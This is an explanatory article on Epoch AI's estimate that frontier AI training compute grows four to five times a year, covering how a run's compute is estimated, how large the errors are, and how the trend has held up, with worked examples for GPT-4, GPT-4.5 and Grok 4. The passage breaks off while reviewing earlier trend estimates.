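# Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training compute grows four to five times a year, and how it has held up

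## What Epoch AI projected and what would count as its holding

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown very fast for more than a decade. In a May 2024 article published by the research group Epoch AI, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated the recent growth at 4 to 5 times a year and recommended that rate as the baseline for expecting future growth. The rate fits the largest known training runs well up to mid-2025. From OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known run grew a little more than fourfold a year. The fit has been weaker since then. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and training compute has mostly grown more slowly for the models that perform best on tests than for the largest models.

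### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, meaning 3 × 10^23 of these steps. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2e25.

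"Training compute" means all the arithmetic in a model's final training run. That includes pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of general data, and post-training, the later phases (including reinforcement learning) that shape its behavior and reasoning. It excludes experiments and failed runs, so training compute can fall from one model to the next while a company's spending on research compute rises. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute of a larger model used to write its training data.

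People track training compute mainly because models trained with more of it have tended to be better. Sevilla and Roldán called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have", and cited an Epoch estimate that about two-thirds of the last decade's improvement in language model performance came from larger scale. A few months later, Epoch cautioned that the relative importance of compute becomes less clear once post-training is included in the comparison. Compute also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP as a threshold for extra obligations on model developers. Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold by about mid-2025. The faster compute grows, the sooner a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional.

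### Epoch AI and its database

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI development and makes forecasts from it. Sevilla is its director, and *Announcing Epoch* lists Sevilla and Roldán among the seven founding members. Epoch AI's main funder is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, which provided $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*.

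The growth estimates are based on a public database of AI models that Epoch's staff compile from papers, company announcements and news coverage. In 2026, Epoch AI counted 3,731 models in the database, but only 1,429 (38%) had a figure for training compute, because developers often publish too little to estimate it. The May 2024 analysis used 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, compared with 98 in Epoch's 2022 study.

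In May 2024, Epoch AI's database counted a model as notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, a state-of-the-art result on a recognized benchmark, historical importance, or significant use. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI has since raised the citation threshold for notable models to 5,000 and also includes models based on training cost alone, usually above $1 million. The database's "frontier" field now marks the top five, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still defines the term by the top ten.

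### What the May 2024 article claimed

Sevilla and Roldán made a claim about past growth and gave advice about the future. The claim, which they called tentative, was that "4-5x/year" is the best current description of how training compute has grown lately. The range is a summary of separate fits to notable models, frontier models, language models and the top models of individual companies, not a margin of error. Most of the fits gave a rate between about 4 and a little over 5.

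Epoch AI found that frontier training compute had grown four to five times a year, and advised using that rate as "a baseline for expectations of growth in the future", before adjusting for "possible bottlenecks or speed-ups". It concluded that the rate is "likely to hold in the near future, absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". The 4–5x projection consists of both the finding and the advice.

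This is a conditional extrapolation. Sevilla and Roldán named no end date, no training run size for any future year and no probability beyond "likely". They gave 90% confidence intervals for the growth rate between 2010 and 2024. A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 90% of the time, if its assumptions hold. A narrow interval therefore means that the data give a precise estimate of past growth, but it doesn't indicate whether that growth will continue.

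In the article, Sevilla and Roldán also checked the trend by starting from GPT-3 and applying growth of 4x and 5x a year. The results came close to the estimated training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models were already out and were in the data used to estimate the trend, so this match is much weaker evidence about future growth than a match with a later model would be.

The conditions make the projection hard to refute. If growth stalled because companies ran short of chips, the projection would still stand as worded, since Sevilla and Roldán had listed chips among the bottlenecks for further study, but it would be useless to anyone who had planned around it. A similar case came up in late 2025, when the Epoch analyst Josh You estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that no new pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP would appear until 2027. Such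 a run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, You said, and OpenAI had begun the year with around 500,000 for all its work. A line that starts at GPT-3 and rises 4x a year reaches 1e27 in spring 2026, so the estimate implied that pre-training would fall behind that line. You's estimate is easier to test than the 4–5x projection because it gives a size and a date, so a single run of that size before 2027 could prove it wrong.

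A fair test therefore has to separate whether compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from whether the stated exceptions excuse a miss. The first is a question of measurement, and is the one that matters to anyone who used the baseline.

### What the yearly rates amount to

Compute that grows 4x a year doubles every 6.0 months, and at 5x a year it doubles every 5.2 months. (The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 / ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor.) The two rates compound to quite different totals, as the table shows, with 3x and 6x for comparison.

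| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7.6 months | 25 months | 9-fold | 243-fold |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 20 months | 16-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 17 months | 25-fold | about 3,100-fold |
| 6x | 4.6 months | 15 months | 36-fold | about 7,800-fold |

After five years, the two ends of the projected range are a factor of 3 apart. Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes its best compute figures, labelled "Confident", as right within a factor of 3 in either direction, and weaker records as right within a factor of 10 or 30. The compute figure for a single run is therefore barely precise enough to distinguish 4x from 5x annual growth after five years, and not precise enough after two, though it can still distinguish either rate from no growth.

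### The August 2024 report on scaling to 2030

Three months after the article, Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which assumes growth of about 4x a year and examines whether physical limits would stop it this decade. It concludes that training runs of 2e29 FLOP "will likely be feasible" by 2030.

The projection extends the trend from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained in 2024 with about 3.8e25 FLOP, using 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. Six years of growth at 4.1x a year gives 3.8e25 × 4.1^6, or roughly 2e29 FLOP. A run of that size would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is also the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

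Epoch then estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow. The ranges below are its 80% intervals. The last column converts them into compound yearly growth over six years from 5e25 FLOP, Epoch's figure for the largest runs in 2024.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 | Growth per year this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several US sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP | 2.7x to 5.8x |
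| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP | 3.5x to 6.8x |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP | 3.3x to 13x |
| Latency (unavoidable delays within and between chips) | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP | 6.3x to 11x |

Power is the tightest constraint. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 needed about 27 megawatts, and a 2e29 FLOP training run would take about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected more efficient chips to cut the power requirement by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by 2 and longer training runs by 3, leaving about 6 gigawatts. For chip supply, Epoch's central estimate was that the largest run could use the computing capacity of 100 million H100s.

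This result supports the bottom of the 4–5x range much more strongly than the top. Six years of 5x growth from the same starting point would end near 8e29 FLOP, four times the size that Epoch judged likely to be feasible. For power, chips and data, the low end of Epoch's interval also implies growth below 4x, so its uncertainty included outcomes in which the trend breaks before 2030.

Epoch's August 2024 claim was that a 2e29 FLOP training run would be feasible by 2030, which doesn't mean Epoch expected one. The cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch said that whether companies or governments would pay for it was outside the report's scope, though it called this "at least plausible". If the largest run of 2030 is far smaller because investors lost interest, the claim could still be right. Epoch AI's September 2025 follow-up, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, put the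 largest run that clusters could support by 2030 on current trends at about 1e29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, although both numbers are round.

### Three quantities that could grow at this rate

Sevilla and Roldán applied the growth rate of 4–5x a year to notable models, frontier models and the size of the very largest models. In their data, all three grew at similar enough rates for one figure to cover them. Those rates could diverge, and different evidence would count against the projection in each case.

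The first test is the size of the record run, meaning a run larger, by the available estimates, than every publicly known run before it. The record stays flat for months and then jumps, so half a year without a new one is no evidence of a slowdown. Over 18 months, however, a trend of 4x a year rises eightfold, which is more than the usual error in the better estimates. A record that stands that long would count against the projection, unless the run was far above the trend to begin with. So would a new record well under a third of the size that the 4x trend implies for its date. Secrecy weakens this test, because outsiders can measure only known runs and companies have become less open. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. If that guess is right, the record has already moved well past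 Grok 4.

The group of top runs gives a steadier signal, because a line fitted to many models depends less on any one of them. A line fitted to models released *after* May 2024 would count against the projection if its slope, and preferably its whole confidence interval, were below 4x a year. A line fitted to the entire period could mask a recent slowdown. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth among the top five language models at 5x a year since 2020, but about four of those years were already over when Sevilla and Roldán wrote. Fitting only the newer models leaves too little data. When Sevilla and Roldán fitted notable models from just the 27 months before their article, the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x.

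For the average notable model, the projection would fail if a trend line fitted to the training compute of all notable models since 2024 rose more slowly than 4x a year. This reading is the furthest from what most people want to know. The average depends on which models Epoch counts as notable, so many small, efficient models that win benchmarks would lower the slope even if the largest runs kept growing at the projected rate. Epoch's newer rule, which admits models for their training cost, pushes the slope up because expensive models are mostly large.

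Epoch ranks frontier models by training compute alone, though readers can easily take "frontier" to mean the models that lead on capability tests. The 4–5x projection did not cover those models. By September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4, Epoch estimated that most state-of-the-art models had used less than 3 times GPT-4's training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant a factor of 56. Some models were larger, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but it did not clearly outperform the best models from competing labs.

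## How the compute of a single training run is estimated, and how wrong it can be

Most companies that train the largest models don't publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from what the companies do disclose. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above 1e25 FLOP, but it rated the figures for only nine as high-precision and had no figure for another eight. Those eight included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Epoch listed because they performed well and their developers had enough chips for a run of that size.

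Epoch has four ways of estimating training compute. It can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and its training data, or multiply the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast they worked. If it knows only what the training cost, it can divide that by the price of compute. When a company discloses none of this, Epoch infers the compute from how well the model does on tests.

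### Counting operations from the model and its data

A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, this forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

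training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token counts once for each time the model trains on it. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP.

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, the formula counts only those active parameters. It also leaves out some smaller parts of the calculation, such as the one that grows with the length of the text.

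Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page in its database documentation, lists this as the preferred method whenever the inputs are available, because it doesn't require a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. For most of the largest closed models, though, the developer has published neither the parameter count nor the token count.

### Counting chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

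training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can do in ideal conditions. Utilization is the fraction of that speed that the training run achieves, and it is well below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI puts it at 30–50% for typical large runs.

GPT-4 is the best-known example. OpenAI has not published its hardware, but Transformer reported that, according to leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the company used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 3.12e14 operations per second. Taking 95 days and 33% utilization:

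25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 3.12e14 × 0.33 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP, a figure also derived from hardware and training time. Assuming 90 days of training and 30% utilization gives 1.8e25, while assuming 100 days and 50% gives 3.4e25. If the leak is right, the remaining uncertainty is less than a factor of 2.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, checked this estimate against the first method. Reports put GPT-4 at about 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens, which gives 2.2e25 FLOP. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations use unofficial reports. If the reports share an origin, the agreement shows only that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other.

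A third method in the same post is to multiply GPT-3's compute by 100, which gives 3e25. The factor of 100 is used because OpenAI has tended to scale up by about that much with each whole-numbered generation. This is a reasonable way to guess the size of one model, but it is useless for testing a growth rate because it already assumes one.

For well-documented models, the two main methods agree closely. Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the fields in the database, uses both to estimate the training compute of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Meta reported 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours, which gives 7.7e23 FLOP at 40% utilization. The model's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens give 8.4e23 FLOP, which is 9% higher. A similar check supports the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. It trained on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, so a total of 3.8e25 FLOP means that the chips ran at about 39% of their peak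 speed, in the middle of the usual range.

Such checks are rarely possible. The database lists 3,731 models, but it gives the number of chips for only 860, the training time for 558, and the kind of utilization figure Epoch prefers for 63.

### Dividing a cost by the price of compute

Sometimes the only public fact is what the training cost. Epoch estimated Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, at 1.1e25 FLOP from its known training cost and the rental prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which the hardware method converts into FLOP.

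Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the same relationship in reverse, to estimate cost from compute. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed of 9.89e14 operations per second. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, a dollar buys about 7e17 FLOP, so $30 million buys about 2.1e25. But their price range spans a factor of 2, and the usual range for utilization adds a factor of 1.7, so the highest compute estimate is 3.3 times the lowest even when the cost is exactly right.

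It often isn't clear what a reported cost includes, either. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated costs both from cloud rental prices and from the value that a company's own hardware loses during training. The cloud figures were about twice as high on average, so dividing a company's internal cost by the public rental price could give a compute estimate that is half the true figure. The estimate could also be too high if the reported cost covers more than the final training run. Cottier and colleagues put the compute for a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Research staff made up 29–49% of development costs for the four models they studied in detail.

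Costs are particularly hard to compare between companies. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware and energy for the final training run cost $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch's figures give Gemini Ultra more than twice as much compute, so on these numbers Google got about three times as much compute per dollar. Google designs its own TPU chips, and Cottier and colleagues valued them at an estimated production cost, not a market price. Estimating Gemini Ultra's compute from its cost, at GPT-4's rate of compute per dollar, would have given a figure about three times too low.

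Companies also tend to be vague. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's comments suggested a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold spread, and recorded 3.4e25 FLOP as its estimate.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When Epoch has no information about a model's size, hardware or cost, it estimates the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge or reasoning. This method, called imputation, works because models trained with more compute tend to score higher.

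Epoch AI collects the benchmark scores of models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute of a model for which only the scores are known, and takes the median of these estimates.

Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, so a curve fitted to old models will overestimate the compute of new ones. Epoch tried to limit this error by using only reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on how much computing they do while answering. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out too long after the reference models.

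The shape of the curve also makes imputation least reliable for models with near-perfect scores. Near the top, a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly, so a small difference in score becomes a large difference in the estimate. On a logistic curve, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated logarithm of compute 2.8 times as much at a score of 90% as at 50%.

Epoch checked the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the rest. It first left out single models, then all three sizes of Llama 3 at once.

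| Model left out | Known compute | Imputed compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B, alone | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B, with its family | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1x too low |
| Llama 3 70B, with its family | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2x too high |
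| Llama 3 405B, with its family | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell whether one model is ten times larger than another. But the test covered only six distinct models, all from companies that publish their models' details. The largest took 3.8e25 FLOP, so the test gives no direct evidence of how well imputation works for the runs that set records after 2024, which were several times larger.

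### Gemini Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4

For the record runs, Epoch has had to mix these methods. Its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 FLOP, combines an imputation from benchmark scores with estimates based on what was known about Google's hardware. Epoch was already using this figure in May 2024 and kept it in the mid-2025 list, where it rates the figure as low-precision.

Epoch's figure for Grok-3 is a pure hardware estimate. Its mid-2025 list gives 4.6e26 FLOP, derived from training time, available hardware, and statements by xAI and its head, Elon Musk. Two of Musk's remarks allow a rough check. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that Grok-3's pre-training took ten times as much compute as Grok-2, on 100,000 H100s. Epoch puts Grok-2 at 3.0e25 FLOP, so Grok-3 would come to about 3e26. According to R&D World, Musk also said that xAI's Colossus supercomputer might be closer to 15 times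 as powerful as its predecessor. A training run 15 times the size of Grok-2's would come to 4.5e26 FLOP, close to Epoch's figure.

R&D World also reported that Grok-3 used around 200 million GPU-hours. At 40% utilization and the H100's usual peak speed, this gives 2.8e26 FLOP. Reaching Epoch's figure of 4.6e26 in the same number of hours would have required 65% utilization, which is well above the normal range, although faster, lower-precision arithmetic could account for it. So Epoch's figure may be too high by a factor of about 1.6, even though it is rated high-precision.

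Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours, starting from Grok-3's training resources and making assumptions about how far xAI had scaled them up. It warned that both this number and its FLOP estimate rest largely on public statements from xAI, "which are often vague". In September 2026, Epoch AI gave the total as approximately 5e26 FLOP. To reach that total in 246 million hours, the H100s would have to average 57% of their usual peak throughput. At 40%, the total would be 3.5e26 FLOP.

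Epoch also estimated that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It reached this figure by two methods, one using rental prices of around $2 per chip-hour and the other using chip depreciation plus electricity. Both methods assume the same 246 million chip-hours, so their agreement is no evidence that the number of hours is right. Any error in the estimate of Grok-3's resources also carries over into the estimate for Grok 4, so the last two records in the series can't be used to check each other.

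### What the confidence labels mean

According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI has defined its confidence labels as 90% confidence intervals since June 2024, a month after it published the 4–5x projection. The interval is a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". A model's label applies to the least certain of three quantities (compute, number of parameters and amount of data), so its compute figure can be more certain than the label suggests.

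Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data, gives examples for each label. An estimate is Confident if the company reports in a technical paper that it used 30,000 H100s for 45 days, Likely if it is based on a detailed leak or a remark on a podcast, and Speculative if it comes from comparing the model with others of similar ability.

The labels are better read as a ranking of how good the evidence is than as measured error bars, as GPT-4 shows. Epoch AI gives it as an example of a Speculative estimate, because the evidence was secondhand. Taken literally, that label would put GPT-4's compute anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, or from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. That range is far wider than the leaked details suggest. Under the wording that Our World in Data reproduces, a detailed leak would make the estimate Likely, but the range for that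 label is still wider than the calculations above suggest.

### GPT-4.5, an estimate that moved

Among the large models, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, has the least stable estimate. Epoch's mid-2025 list puts its training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4's. That figure was apparently imputed from benchmark scores.

Other evidence points to a much larger run. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's cost directly from its hardware, explaining that it had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. Its evidence about the cluster included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days (10th to 90th percentile for both ranges).

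Applying the hardware formula to the middle of each range (the geometric mean), about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million H100-hours, gives 2.6e26 FLOP at 40% utilization. At the same utilization, the two low ends give 1.2e26 and the two high ends give 5.6e26. Even with 30% utilization, the low ends give 9e25, well above the list's figure of 6.4e25. The middle case would match that figure only if the chips had run at about 10% of their peak speed.

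OpenAI's comments fit the larger figure. According to Lockwood's notes on an OpenAI discussion of GPT-4.5's pre-training, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was big enough. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1e26 FLOP. The 10x jump was a goal, though, and Tootoonchian may have been counting efficiency gains as well as raw compute. Training across several clusters also makes it harder to estimate the size of the run from one site.

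GPT-4.5's training compute can also be estimated from its cost. In a September 2025 article, Epoch AI wrote that it expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, whose cost it put at around $500 million. If GPT-4.5 cost $450 million, that would buy 225 million H100-hours at $2 each, or about 3.2e26 FLOP at 40% utilization. If GPT-4.5 instead got as much compute per dollar as Epoch's figures imply for Grok 4, the total would be closer to 4.6e26 FLOP. However, when explaining how new training methods save money, the same article used "around $200 million" for GPT-4.5's pre-training, which would buy only about 1.4e26 FLOP at the same $2 rate and 40% utilization.

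| Evidence for GPT-4.5 | Implied compute |
|---|---|
| Epoch's mid-2025 list | 6.4e25 |
| $200 million of pre-training | 1.4e26 |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1e26 |
| Cluster size and duration | 2.6e26 (1.2e26 to 5.6e26) |
| Cost slightly below Grok 4's | 3.2e26 to 4.6e26 |

Without the first row, the estimates agree to within a factor of about 3, and the most reasonable reading seems to be between 2e26 and 3e26. If so, the figure in the list is too low by a factor of 3 to 5, which is at or beyond the edge of the errors Epoch found when it tested imputation.

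The choice of reference models probably explains much of the difference. The blogger tmychow fitted benchmark scores to compute using only Meta's Llama 3 models, assumed that GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and found that its scores were on or above the fitted line. Using the same line to estimate GPT-4.5's compute from its scores would give at least 2.5e26 FLOP. Epoch's reference models were at least as efficient as Llama 3, and more efficient references lead to lower estimates. By 2025 many models also got much of their performance from better post-training, so using them as references could greatly underestimate the compute of a model that relied mainly on a huge pre-training run.

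### Arithmetic that is hard to count

All these methods work best for pre-training, where a model is trained on a fixed amount of text and the chips do much the same thing for months. The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six. Generation also uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assumed utilization of 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, but for reinforcement learning they gave 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

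An hour of reinforcement learning may therefore use only a fraction of the FLOP of an hour of pre-training on the same chip, so chip-hours alone no longer determine a model's compute. If half of Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the other half to pre-training at 40%, the total would be 2.2e26 FLOP, less than half of Epoch's figure. The real split isn't public, and xAI may have used its chips more efficiently than this.

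Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported xAI's statement that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The effect on total training compute depends on reinforcement learning's share of Grok 3's compute, which this comparison doesn't give. A tenfold increase would add only 9% to the total if that share was 1%, but 90% if it was 10%. The lower share was typical of earlier models, since Epoch AI says that until around September 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

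Low-precision arithmetic also complicates the estimate. Chips can work faster if they store each number in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. Epoch AI counts operations equally at any precision, but a hardware estimate has to account for precision because it determines the chip's peak speed. Denain and Wu used 9.89e14 operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513e15 for 8-bit, so a wrong guess about precision changes the estimate by a factor of 1.5. At the 8-bit speed, Epoch's totals for Grok-3 and Grok 4 would imply utilization of only 42% and 37%, both quite normal. Precision also affects comparisons over time. When a company moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, its FLOP count can rise by half with the same chips and training time, although each operation is less precise.

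Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, is harder still to account for, because estimators must also decide what to include. If a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, generating them takes about 2e24 FLOP, or less than 1% of Grok 4's total. Training that model may have taken 100 times as much. Including its training could give a small model trained on the text a compute estimate as high as a very large model's.

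Epoch AI's existing rules don't settle whether a model's training compute should include the compute a separate model used to generate its training data. If developers build a new model on top of an older one, Epoch includes the older model's pre-training in the total. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Epoch counted the simulated games, which made up most of its training compute. But a separate model that supplies training data is neither a base model nor part of the same training process. A copy of Epoch's data that DataHub published in March 2026 has a main column for training compute and separate columns for post-training compute, the compute used to generate synthetic data, and upper and lower bounds on training compute.

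### How an error in one run affects the growth rate

The simplest way to calculate a growth rate is to compare two runs. If the first took C₀ FLOP and the second took C₁ FLOP t years later, then the yearly growth factor is:

g = (C₁ / C₀)^(1/t)

If the estimate of the later run is too high by a factor of f, the ratio C₁/C₀ is also too high by f, and the growth factor is too high by f^(1/t). If the estimate is too low by f, the growth factor is too low by f^(1/t). The effect shrinks as t grows, because the error is spread over more years.

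Compute estimates imputed from benchmarks are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in the estimate for the last run changes the measured annual growth factor by 2.2^(1/4.7) = 1.18, or 18%, over the 4.7 years from GPT-3 to Grok-3, and by 2.2^(1/1.2) = 1.93, or 93%, over the 1.2 years from Gemini Ultra to Grok-3. The table shows the growth someone would measure if compute had really grown 4x a year but the estimate for the last run was wrong.

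| Error in the last run | Measured over 4.7 years | Measured over 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (8-bit taken for 16-bit, or the reverse) | 3.7x to 4.4x | 2.9x to 5.6x |
| 2.2x (average error of imputation) | 3.4x to 4.7x | 2.1x to 7.7x |
| 3x (limit for "Confident") | 3.2x to 5.1x | 1.6x to 10x |
| 10x (limit for "Likely") | 2.5x to 6.5x | 0.6x to 27x |

An error of 3x still leaves the measured growth rate close to 4x a year when the period is nearly five years long. Over little more than a year, the same error could make steady growth look like near-stagnation or a tenfold annual increase. Showing that growth sped up or slowed down between two neighboring record runs therefore takes much better data than measuring growth over the whole period since GPT-3.

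GPT-4.5, released almost two years after GPT-4, shows how much the measured growth rate can depend on the compute estimate for one model. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4e25 FLOP to train, OpenAI's training compute grew about 1.8x a year between the two models, far below the projected four to five times a year. If it took 2.6e26 FLOP, the growth was about 3.6x a year, close to the projected rate.

An error in the estimate for the earlier run also distorts the growth estimate, but in the opposite direction. This error is small for GPT-3 because OpenAI published its parameter count (175 billion) and the number of training tokens (300 billion), which give 3.15e23 FLOP. If the estimates for two runs are each typically off by a factor of 2.2, and their errors are independent, their ratio is typically off by a factor of about 3. Errors that both estimates share cancel out. For example, if Epoch assumed too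 high a utilization for both Grok-3 and Grok 4, it could be wrong about the compute of each and still be right about how much more Grok 4 used.

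## Trend lines fitted to many models, and how Epoch revised them

Epoch calculates growth rates by fitting lines to many models at once, because an error of 2x or 3x in one compute estimate can ruin a comparison between two training runs but has much less effect on a trend fitted to dozens of models. The rates it has published for the largest models range from 2.3x a year in 2022 to 5.3x in 2024. Much of this variation came from changes to the rules for which models and years to include. When the rules stayed roughly the same, new data barely changed the estimate.

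### How Epoch fits a growth rate

If compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm grows by the same amount every year, so a graph of the logarithm against time is a straight line. Epoch places each model on such a graph by its release date and training compute. It then finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × release date in years

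Compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year, where b is the slope of the trend line in powers of ten per year. A slope of 0.60 means growth of 4x a year, and 0.70 means 5x.

Epoch usually estimates the slope's precision with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a random sample the same size as the list of models, with replacement, so some models appear several times and others not at all. It then fits a line to the sample and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 90% of the slopes form the 90% confidence interval. A wide interval means that the growth rate depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

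An error in one model's compute estimate has little effect on a trend fitted to many models. Suppose 42 models come out at even intervals over five and a half years, which is close to the data behind one of Epoch's 2025 fits. Tripling the estimate for a model near the end of the period would raise the growth rate by only about 3%, for example from 4.8x to 4.9x a year. In a later list, Epoch AI roughly tripled the estimate for GPT-4.5, from 6.4e25 to 2.1e26 FLOP, and lowered the one for Grok-3 from 4.6e26 to 3.5e26.

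### The 2022 estimates

The first attempts at a trend line used very few models and produced very different results. In 2018, OpenAI's Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used a sample of 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5x a year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, or growth of less than 1.5x a year. Much of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, which sat near the end of the first trend and at the start of the second. DeepMind introduced it in October 2017, and by the estimates of the time, GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute almost three years later.

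In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 systems going back to 1952. They fitted a trend to 98 models from 2010 onward and found that training compute doubled every 5.6 months. That is 4.4x a year (95% interval 3.8x to 5.3x), which Epoch has often rounded to 4x. To allow for errors in the compute estimates, they multiplied each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 in every bootstrap sample.

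They got a much lower rate for the largest models, which they fitted separately. They thought a separate trend of "large-scale" models had begun in late 2015, when companies started to spend far more on a few projects. In their main fit of 16 models, training compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3x a year (95% interval 1.6x to 3.0x). A variant with 19 models from 2016 onward gave 2.2x.

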